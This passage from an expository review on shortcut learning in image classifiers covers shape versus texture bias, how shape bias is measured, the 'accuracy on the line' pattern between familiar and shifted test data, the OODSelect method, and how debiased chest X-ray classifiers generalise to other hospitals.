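Instead of comparing methods, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, asked whether a network's shape bias predicts its accuracy. They collected 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training, since architecture can affect both quantities. The training methods included augmentation, stylised images, contrastive learning and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Gavrikov and Keuper then measured four kinds of generalisation:

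| Kind | Test images |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | ImageNet validation images, the same images with revised labels, ImageNetV2 |
| Robustness | Two sets of artificial corruptions, ImageNet-A |
| Concepts | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized ImageNet |
| Adversarial robustness | Images altered to fool the network being tested |

The only consistent pattern was that networks with higher shape bias had lower in-distribution accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, those with higher shape bias had moderately better accuracy on the concept images, but shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on the other kinds of images. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on concept images and under adversarial attack was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and fell on either side.

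Only strongly texture-biased networks improved much on ImageNet-A, but a strong texture bias did not guarantee good results there. The most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, did 10.4% worse than the best network, which had a shape bias of 17%.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested other differences from human vision. One was the ability to classify images filtered to leave only fine detail. People can barely recognise such images, yet networks that could use some fine detail tended to do better on every kind of generalisation except adversarial robustness. Another was the critical band, the range of detail sizes at which added noise disrupts recognition. Networks with a narrower band tended to be more accurate on familiar and corrupted images but had worse adversarial robustness. No single bias explained all four kinds of generalisation.

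Such correlations cannot settle whether raising shape bias helps. Each training method alters much more than the preference for shape, and these side effects could hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one. The 48 networks are also not fully independent observations, because the adversarially trained ones share a recipe and differ only in the type and strength of the attack. The concept category also includes Stylized ImageNet, which favours any network trained on stylised images.

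The study is evidence against the claim that greater reliance on shape reliably improves accuracy on unfamiliar images. If the claim were true, the improvement should have appeared across training methods, and it did not. The study leaves open whether a particular way of encouraging reliance on shape helps with a particular distribution shift.

### What shape bias measures

All these correlations depend on the shape bias score, which may not measure reliance on shape very well. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that manages 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as many images. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising shapes. *Low-Pass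 Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) similarly points out that a network can score highly by getting a few shapes right and giving nonsensical answers for the rest.

Both counts matter because a network can rely less on texture and still fail to recognise most shapes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports that its network, which penalises texture features, reduced texture bias on cue-conflict images to 29.7%. Its shape accuracy was 29.8%, so it still failed to identify the shape in about seven images out of ten.

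Kim and colleagues also question the images. Style transfer does not control how much of the shape or texture survives, and in some images one of them is almost invisible. When 88 people classified samples, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The style can also carry over parts of the outline of the object that supplied the texture, while the content captures edges better than whole silhouettes. This would fit the results in *BiasBed*, where training on stylised images helped with edges but not silhouettes.

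The third problem is that measured shape bias depends on which answers the scoring allows. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" but the scoring allows only "cat" and "dog", whichever of those two it ranks higher counts as its answer. CNNs trained on ImageNet averaged 4% accuracy for shape and 21% for texture on the cue-conflict images when all labels were allowed, and 20% and 30% when labels were restricted. Dividing the shape accuracy by the sum of the two gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

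As a replacement, Kim and colleagues propose REFINED-BIAS, which presents the cues separately. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images each. The measure looks at where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all labels. If $r_i$ is that position for image $i$, sensitivity to a cue is

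$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Positions 1, 2 and 4 on three images would give a sensitivity of $(1+0.5+0.25)/3\approx0.58$. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture, and define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

REFINED-BIAS changes some conclusions. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 77% on the cue-conflict images but 49% on REFINED-BIAS. Adversarial training greatly raises shape preference on the cue-conflict images but does not significantly change it on REFINED-BIAS. Across 32 ResNet-50 models, those with a higher shape preference on REFINED-BIAS tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in the cue-conflict data. Gavrikov and Keuper's clearest result may therefore depend on how they measured shape bias.

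REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture scores come from different classes, so a network that is good at recognising clocks will seem to rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that training methods have the effects the researchers expected, which makes agreement with those expectations less informative. A generally better network should recognise both kinds of image more often, so some correlation between sensitivity and ImageNet accuracy is unsurprising. Their main comparisons use accuracy on familiar images, so they don't show whether either sensitivity predicts accuracy on shifted ones.

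### Removing a cue instead of setting it against another

A network may follow texture when shape and texture conflict and still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They point out that texture has an advantage in cue-conflict images because it covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that masking the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as stylised training did on the original images.

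A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them, but only 28% with 36 squares. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the parts of an object. A modern training recipe raised the 36-square figure to 62%, compared with 76% for people. Networks for satellite images depended more on texture and those for medical images more on colour, so suppressing texture could remove useful evidence in some applications.

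Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling 36 squares may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. They estimated the damage from a ratio $J$, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, using image features that do not come from a neural network:

$$\text{damage}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

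When blurring and bending damaged the images equally, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

Jiang and colleagues changed both the image edits and the damage scale, so their result does not directly overturn the earlier one. Blurring weakens edges along with texture. Burgert and colleagues measured that a typical Gaussian blur preserved 66% of an image's shape information, compared with 80% for their edge-preserving filter. The damage scale may also be unreliable, because Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 feature dimensions to 800 images and used the same images as the undamaged reference. Whether CNNs rely more on texture or on local shape remains unsettled, and the answer depends on what counts as an equal loss of each.

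### A recent case for shape

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent support for shape-based training. Its training images start blurred, pale and low in contrast, as they would appear to a newborn, and gradually become clearer until they match adult vision. The table shows results for three settings of this schedule, each used to train a ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs.

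| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 63.0% |
| Developmental, tuned for accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
| Developmental, balanced | 83% | 4.3 points below ordinary |
| Developmental, tuned for shape | 90% | Not given here |

The version tuned for accuracy doubled shape bias and gained two points on familiar images. A network can therefore have a high shape bias without losing in-distribution accuracy, although Gavrikov and Keuper's networks tended to be less accurate when their shape bias was higher. Lu and colleagues chose the settings on a smaller dataset and reused them without further tuning, so the results are less likely to come from a lucky choice of settings. Under severe noise, blur and weather effects, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.

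They also tested whether the networks could identify abstract shapes formed by the layout of a natural scene. The version tuned for shape identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training and 14.3% for stylised training. The low score for stylised training is further evidence that a network with a high shape bias on cue-conflict images does not necessarily use overall shape.

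It is less clear that greater use of shape caused the robustness. The schedule includes training on blurred and low-contrast images, so some of the test corruptions resemble the training data. When Lu and colleagues trained networks with only one part of the schedule, the contrast changes contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. That fits their explanation, but it also fits the one Mummadi and colleagues gave for stylised images, that the altered training images produce both effects. Edge maps separated the two effects by raising shape bias without consistently improving robustness, but the developmental schedule has not yet been tested in a comparable way.

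## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

The balanced version of the developmental schedule did worse than ordinary training on familiar photographs but much better on corrupted ones. On many other shifts, the classifiers that do best on ID images also do best on OOD images, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". Some conclude that shortcuts rarely matter in practice, which would leave debiasing methods little to correct. Critics reply that the pattern depends on the test sets and models chosen, and that averages can hide exceptions.

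### The line and the probit scale

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later dataset collected in a similar way, a straight line fitted to the two accuracies accounted for 99.7% of the variation. The figure was 99.6% for ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite images. For wildlife photographs from new camera traps, it was only 88% for pretrained networks and 54% for networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2, models stayed on the same line when their size, training time or number of training images changed, although their accuracy changed.

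The points fall on a straight line only after a change of scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of about 1. The scale stretches the extremes, so going from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 60%. The fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}})+b.$$

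Suppose one ordinary model has 80% ID accuracy and 50% OOD accuracy, and another has 90% and 67%. Their ID probits are 0.84 and 1.28, and their OOD probits are 0 and 0.44, so the line through them has slope $a$ = 1 and intercept $b$ = −0.84. A model with 82% ID accuracy has an ID probit of 0.92, so its predicted OOD probit is about 0.07, which corresponds to 53% accuracy. A line through the raw percentages would give nearly the same answer here, but it would predict negative OOD accuracy for any model below about 50% ID accuracy.

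Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use such a line as a baseline. If $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that ordinary models reach at each level of ID accuracy, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

A debiased model with 82% ID and 60% OOD accuracy has a gap of 22 points. An ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would have a gap of 29 points, so the debiased model's effective robustness is about 7 points.

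### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let an image's features be normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is now the size of the shift along it. The new accuracy satisfies

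$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes. All linear classifiers then lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, for example, 90% ID accuracy corresponds to 82% OOD accuracy.

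The explanation also suggests that accuracies should depart from the line when the shift weakens a cue that some classifiers use. In that case, $\Delta$ is no longer random with respect to their weights, and the last term lowers accuracy most for the classifiers that use the cue most. A change in the shape of the noise can also weaken the linear relationship. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 93% for noise that had the same covariance as the images.

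### What the line implies about shortcuts

A shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so if many models relied on shortcuts to different degrees, the models with the highest ID accuracy should often do badly on shifted data. In 2022, Florian Wenzel and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a large comparison of pretrained networks and did not find it. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) quote the advice Wenzel and colleagues gave to practitioners who want robust models: "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error".

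Whether a trade-off appears depends on what happens to the cue. Suppose a classifier adds up two measurements, one of the object and one of the background. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and, in the training data, an average of 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If the background gets $r$ times the object's weight and its average changes from 1 to $m$ in the test data, accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+rm}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right).$$

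| Weight of background ($r$) | ID ($m=1$) | Slightly weaker cue ($m=0.8$) | Useless cue ($m=0$) | Reversed cue ($m=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

When the background cue is only slightly weaker in the shifted data, models that rely on it more are more accurate on both familiar and shifted data. Relying on the background lowers accuracy on shifted data only when the cue becomes much weaker or reverses.

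Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this to criticize current test sets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

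Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data. They call these datasets misspecified because the shifts do not test what researchers use them to test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS. If this criticism is right, the failure of specialised methods to beat ordinary training (ERM) on DomainBed is weak evidence about how well those methods remove shortcuts. For new test sets, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that change correlations, such as a pandemic.

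The absence of a line does not prove that a test set measures reliance on shortcuts. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the line without reversing any cue. A line can also appear when a cue does reverse, if all the models rely on it to a similar extent. In the example above, let every model give the background half the object's weight ($r=0.5$), and let the models differ only in how clearly they pick up the object. Object signals of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give the following accuracies:

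| Object signal | ID | OOD, reversed cue | OOD if the model ignored the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 50% | 69% |
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 81% | 93% |

On the probit scale, these models lie exactly on a line, very close to the one through the two baselines in the earlier example. Yet the shortcut lowers each model's OOD accuracy by 12 to 19 points. A correlation across models depends only on how the models differ, so it does not measure a weakness they share and cannot establish that shortcuts are harmless.

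The distance between the line and equal accuracy is more informative, but it also includes any difference in how hard the images are. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on both CIFAR-10 and its newer copy, without training them on either. Their accuracy differed less between the two sets than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, so part of the usual drop probably comes from fitting the original CIFAR-10. The rest of the drop seems to occur because the newer images are harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

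### Where the line bends or turns downwards

Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

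Using the same dataset, Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random training seed, froze the features, and retrained each network's last layer with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs. This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, more epochs generally meant slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

To cover a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 last layers $g_i$ at once, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

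$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of features for image $x$, and each gradient measures how much a small change in each feature would change the classifier's score. The penalty is large when two classifiers' scores depend on the same features in the same way. Among the resulting classifiers, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the classifiers that were most accurate on images from the new hospital were not the most accurate on familiar images.

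Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models they compared. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. They make the same criticism of Spawrious, on which Lynch and colleagues found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Every method in that study had been tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98–99%, so ID accuracy varied too little to show a correlation.

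Four of five further datasets also showed some inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the highest ID accuracy typically did not have the highest OOD accuracy, and the same trade-off appeared between training methods. Selecting models by ID accuracy can therefore discard the models that a debiasing method is meant to produce.

These results show that inverse correlations occur in real data, but not how often. On Camelyon17, the ERM classifiers differed very little in ID accuracy, and the trend was clearer for some networks than for others. The clearest evidence comes from last layers that Teney and colleagues deliberately trained to differ from one another, and few engineers would train a classifier that way.

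Wrong labels are another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, argue that noisy data can make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use incidental details of the image. Relying on them may do little harm on ID images but cause errors when a shift changes those details. Noise can also make a shortcut more predictive than the intended feature. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape only because some labels are flipped.

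### How OODSelect finds hidden exceptions

A linear trend across a whole test set can also hide subsets that don't follow it. Teney and colleagues cite work by Gal Kaplun and colleagues, who found a subset of CIFAR images on which better classifiers do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets systematically.

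They first trained many models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, pretraining and settings. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell scans with any abnormal finding from scans with none. They measured each model's ID accuracy, then tested the model on 71,433 scans from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. The results form a matrix $Z$ with one row per model and one column per OOD image, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classified image $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise.

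The method then looks for $S$ images on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. Each image $j$ gets a selection value $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and model $i$'s accuracy on the selection is $\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j/\sum_j s_j$. An optimiser adjusts the values to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}},\text{Acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

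with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the selection close to the requested size. The images are chosen using 60% of the models, another 20% serve to pick the best configuration, and the reported correlation comes from the remaining 20%.

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on all the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them (77%). An appendix gives −0.46 for a selection of the same size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the exact strength is uncertain. The correlation was close to zero at 60,000 images and −0.83 at 50,000.

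An average can hide this. For example, three models are tested on 1,000 OOD images, of which OODSelect would pick 800.

| ID accuracy | Correct out of 800 selected | Correct out of the other 200 | OOD accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 576 (72%) | 80 (40%) | 65.6% |
| 85% | 568 (71%) | 120 (60%) | 68.8% |
| 90% | 560 (70%) | 160 (80%) | 72.0% |

Overall accuracy rises with ID accuracy because of large gains on 200 images. Accuracy on the other 800 falls by only two points, but it falls so consistently as ID accuracy rises that the correlation is almost exactly −1.

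The size of the selection also doesn't show how many images contribute to the decline. All three models might get the same 500 of the 800 images right and the same 200 wrong. The whole decline would then come from the remaining 100 images, of which the models get 76, 68 and 60 right. The other 700 don't affect the direction of the trend, so OODSelect can include them to reach the requested size. The 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many on which better models do no worse.

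### Did the selection create the result?

OODSelect searches for negative correlations, so finding them is unsurprising. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore compare its selections with random images and with the images that most models misclassified. For each dataset, the table gives correlations for the largest selection that they count as showing an inverse relation. VLCS combines four collections of ordinary photographs, and PACS tests models on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, limiting the influence of a few extreme ones.

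| OOD data | All images | Selected images | Selected | Random | Hardest | Selected, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
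| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Random selections keep the original correlation, so a smaller test set alone does not explain the result. Difficulty does not fully explain it either, since the hardest 7,500 X-rays have a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect picked. When the set of hardest images is very small, the correlation is zero, presumably because every model gets all of them wrong.

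Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for X-rays, Terra Incognita and VLCS, but not for the largest selections from hospital 5 or PACS, where the rank correlation is positive. A few outlying models may have produced the negative correlations in those two cases. However, a smaller selection of 15,000 images from hospital 5 has a clearly negative rank correlation of −0.71.

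Testing on held-out models guards against selections that fit the accidental errors of particular networks. But many held-out models are closely related to those used for selection, as ResNet-152 is to ResNet-50. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore also separated whole architecture families, for example by selecting with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. The strength of the correlation changed, but for X-rays it remained negative, so the selections capture something that different networks have in common.

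The common factor could be mislabelled images rather than a shortcut. They would produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to recognise the true class and so disagree with the wrong label. This would also hold for new models and architectures. The comparison with the hardest images only partly addresses the problem, since weak models may be scored as correct on many mislabelled images.

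Results for vision-language models, which learn from images with captions, are slight evidence that the selected images are not mostly mislabelled. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models without training them on any of the datasets. The models' accuracy on the selected images correlated positively with their accuracy on the ID images, with correlations ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the selected images were mostly mislabelled, the models that did better on the ID images should have done worse on the selected ones as well.

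This argument is weaker for the medical images, which have only two classes. A model that nearly always gives the same answer scores about the same on any two sets with a similar mix of classes, which would also produce a high correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence that vision-language models are robust. Either both sets of images are new to the model or, if its pretraining data included these public datasets, both are familiar.

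Naming the cues that misled the models would be more convincing. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones show centred bobcats in daylight, much like the training images. The selected X-rays differ from the full set in the patients' sex and race, and in how often they show pleural conditions and medical devices. These differences do not identify what misled the models. Automatic descriptions were even less useful, and one described the selected images from VLCS as "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS is a collection of everyday photographs.

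### Is a correlation spurious if it helps on average?

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, which they attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate. Almost any useful cue misleads on some images. Fur is good evidence of an animal, for example, but its absence is misleading when the animal is a hairless cat. A search through thousands of images may only collect the cases in which a generally reliable cue fails.

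The numerical example partly supports this view. The model with 90% ID accuracy scores two points lower than the model with 80% on the selected images but 40 points higher on the rest, so it is the better choice unless the selected kind of image makes up more than about 95% of the images in use.

A counterargument is that average accuracy may hide harm to a recognisable group of people, and that the training and test data can share the same bias. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a link between occupation and gender. If the link holds in both datasets, a model that relies on it will seem to generalise well, but its errors will fall on people who do not fit the pattern. By Steinmann and colleagues' definition, such a cue is spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, however well it predicts the label.

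The two sides disagree partly over the meaning of a word. The practical questions are whether the images on which a cue fails belong to an identifiable group, and whether that group might become more common or be harmed more by errors. OODSelect can suggest which images to examine, but a negative correlation alone is not enough to answer either question.

### Judging methods that lower ID accuracy

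Many debiasing methods lower ID accuracy. Where accuracy on the line holds, OOD accuracy would normally fall too. Effective robustness adjusts for this expected drop, so it can be positive even when a method lowers OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy from the original model to the modified one.

The debiased model with 82% ID and 60% OOD accuracy has about 7 points of effective robustness, whichever baseline it came from. If the baseline had 80% ID and 50% OOD accuracy, the model's relative robustness is 10 points, and the method improved both accuracies. If the baseline had 90% and 67%, the model's relative robustness is −7 points. The method then lowered both accuracies, although the model's OOD accuracy is unusually high for its ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues require a useful method to have both positive effective robustness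 and positive relative robustness. In 2020 they found few models that met this requirement and none with large values for both.

On a test set where the line slopes downwards, a gain in OOD accuracy is not enough to show effective robustness either. In the example with 800 selected images, a method that took a model from 90% to 80% ID accuracy and from 70% to 72% on the selection would have positive relative robustness. But an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy also scores 72%, so the method's effective robustness is zero. Stopping training early might have had the same effect. This problem is especially likely with OODSelect, which picks images on which models with lower ID accuracy do better.

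A fair comparison needs ordinary models with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy as the debiased model. These are easy to make by shortening training or using fewer images. If the debiased model beats them on a test where the cue it was meant to ignore is misleading, and also beats the original model there, its lower ID accuracy is no reason to reject it. In Colored MNIST, any model that stops using colour must lose some ID accuracy. The same model will do worse on a test set where the cue still helps, so it is the wrong choice for someone whose future images resemble that test set.

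## Do debiased medical classifiers hold up at other hospitals?

A hospital that adopts a diagnostic classifier usually cannot tell in advance which cues will still help with its own patients. Medical images contain many incidental cues, such as the metal markers that distinguish left from right on an X-ray, or a ruler beside a mole. Networks can also recognise a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray. Another hospital may differ in many of these respects at once. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares six collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A collapsed lung appears in 28.4% of the images in one collection and 0.3% in another, and the share of patients over 80 ranges from 0.9% to 22.6%.

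Most medical studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for an image, $x^+$ a random patient with the disease and $x^-$ a random patient without it, then

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big),$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the detector that learned to recognise hospitals. The training X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The detector's AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

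The internal AUC of 0.931 is misleading because it comes from pooling patients from Mount Sinai and NIH. The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so the network did no worse in Indiana than at either training site. In about three-quarters of the pairs that the pooled AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia and the patient without it came from different hospitals, and in about 98% of those pairs the one with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

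To test whether the network relied on this difference, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
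| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The improvement is clear, but the decline is less certain because the Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia and each score there could easily be off by 0.09.

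Developers of early COVID-19 detectors took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so an image's source fully predicted its diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on two such pairs of collections. The AUC of the network trained on the first pair fell from 0.992 on that pair to 0.76 on the second. The AUC of the network trained on the second pair fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half and about 60% of their advantage over guessing, respectively.

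DeGrave and colleagues then gave an infected patient's X-ray the side marker from an uninfected patient's X-ray. This cut the network's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, far more than swapping random patches did. The network still predicted COVID-19 for that image, so its prediction did not depend on the marker alone. The drop in AUC persisted when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of infection in the lungs, so external patients with few such signs do not fully account for it.

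Debiasing methods fail here because source and diagnosis coincide perfectly, as Janizek points out in an article by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

A good external score would not have ruled out shortcuts in these networks either. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both sites, a network that recognises sex will seem to detect the disease at both. Zech and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a network can learn to detect the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the collapse itself. That works at any hospital that treats patients this way, but it fails for untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

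### Methods that use several hospitals

IRM and similar methods need training data from several sources, which hospitals can supply. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compares ERM with seven such methods, including IRM and Group DRO. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford and tested them on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The table shows AUCs for settings chosen using held-out images from the training hospitals. For the last row, the researchers removed images so that pneumonia was much more common in men than in women in the training data (20% against 2% in Boston) but equally common in both in the test data.

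| Task | ERM | Best of the seven | ERM trained on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight diagnoses | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.841 |
| Pneumonia, linked to sex in training | 0.640 | 0.653 | 0.840 |

CORAL, which aligns the mean and covariance of the features across hospitals, had the best result of the seven methods in both pneumonia tasks. Its lead of 0.038 in the second row is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's score over five repetitions (0.053), and picking the best of seven results tends to overstate the winner's advantage. In the last task, no method both improved the AUC and made error rates more equal between men and women.

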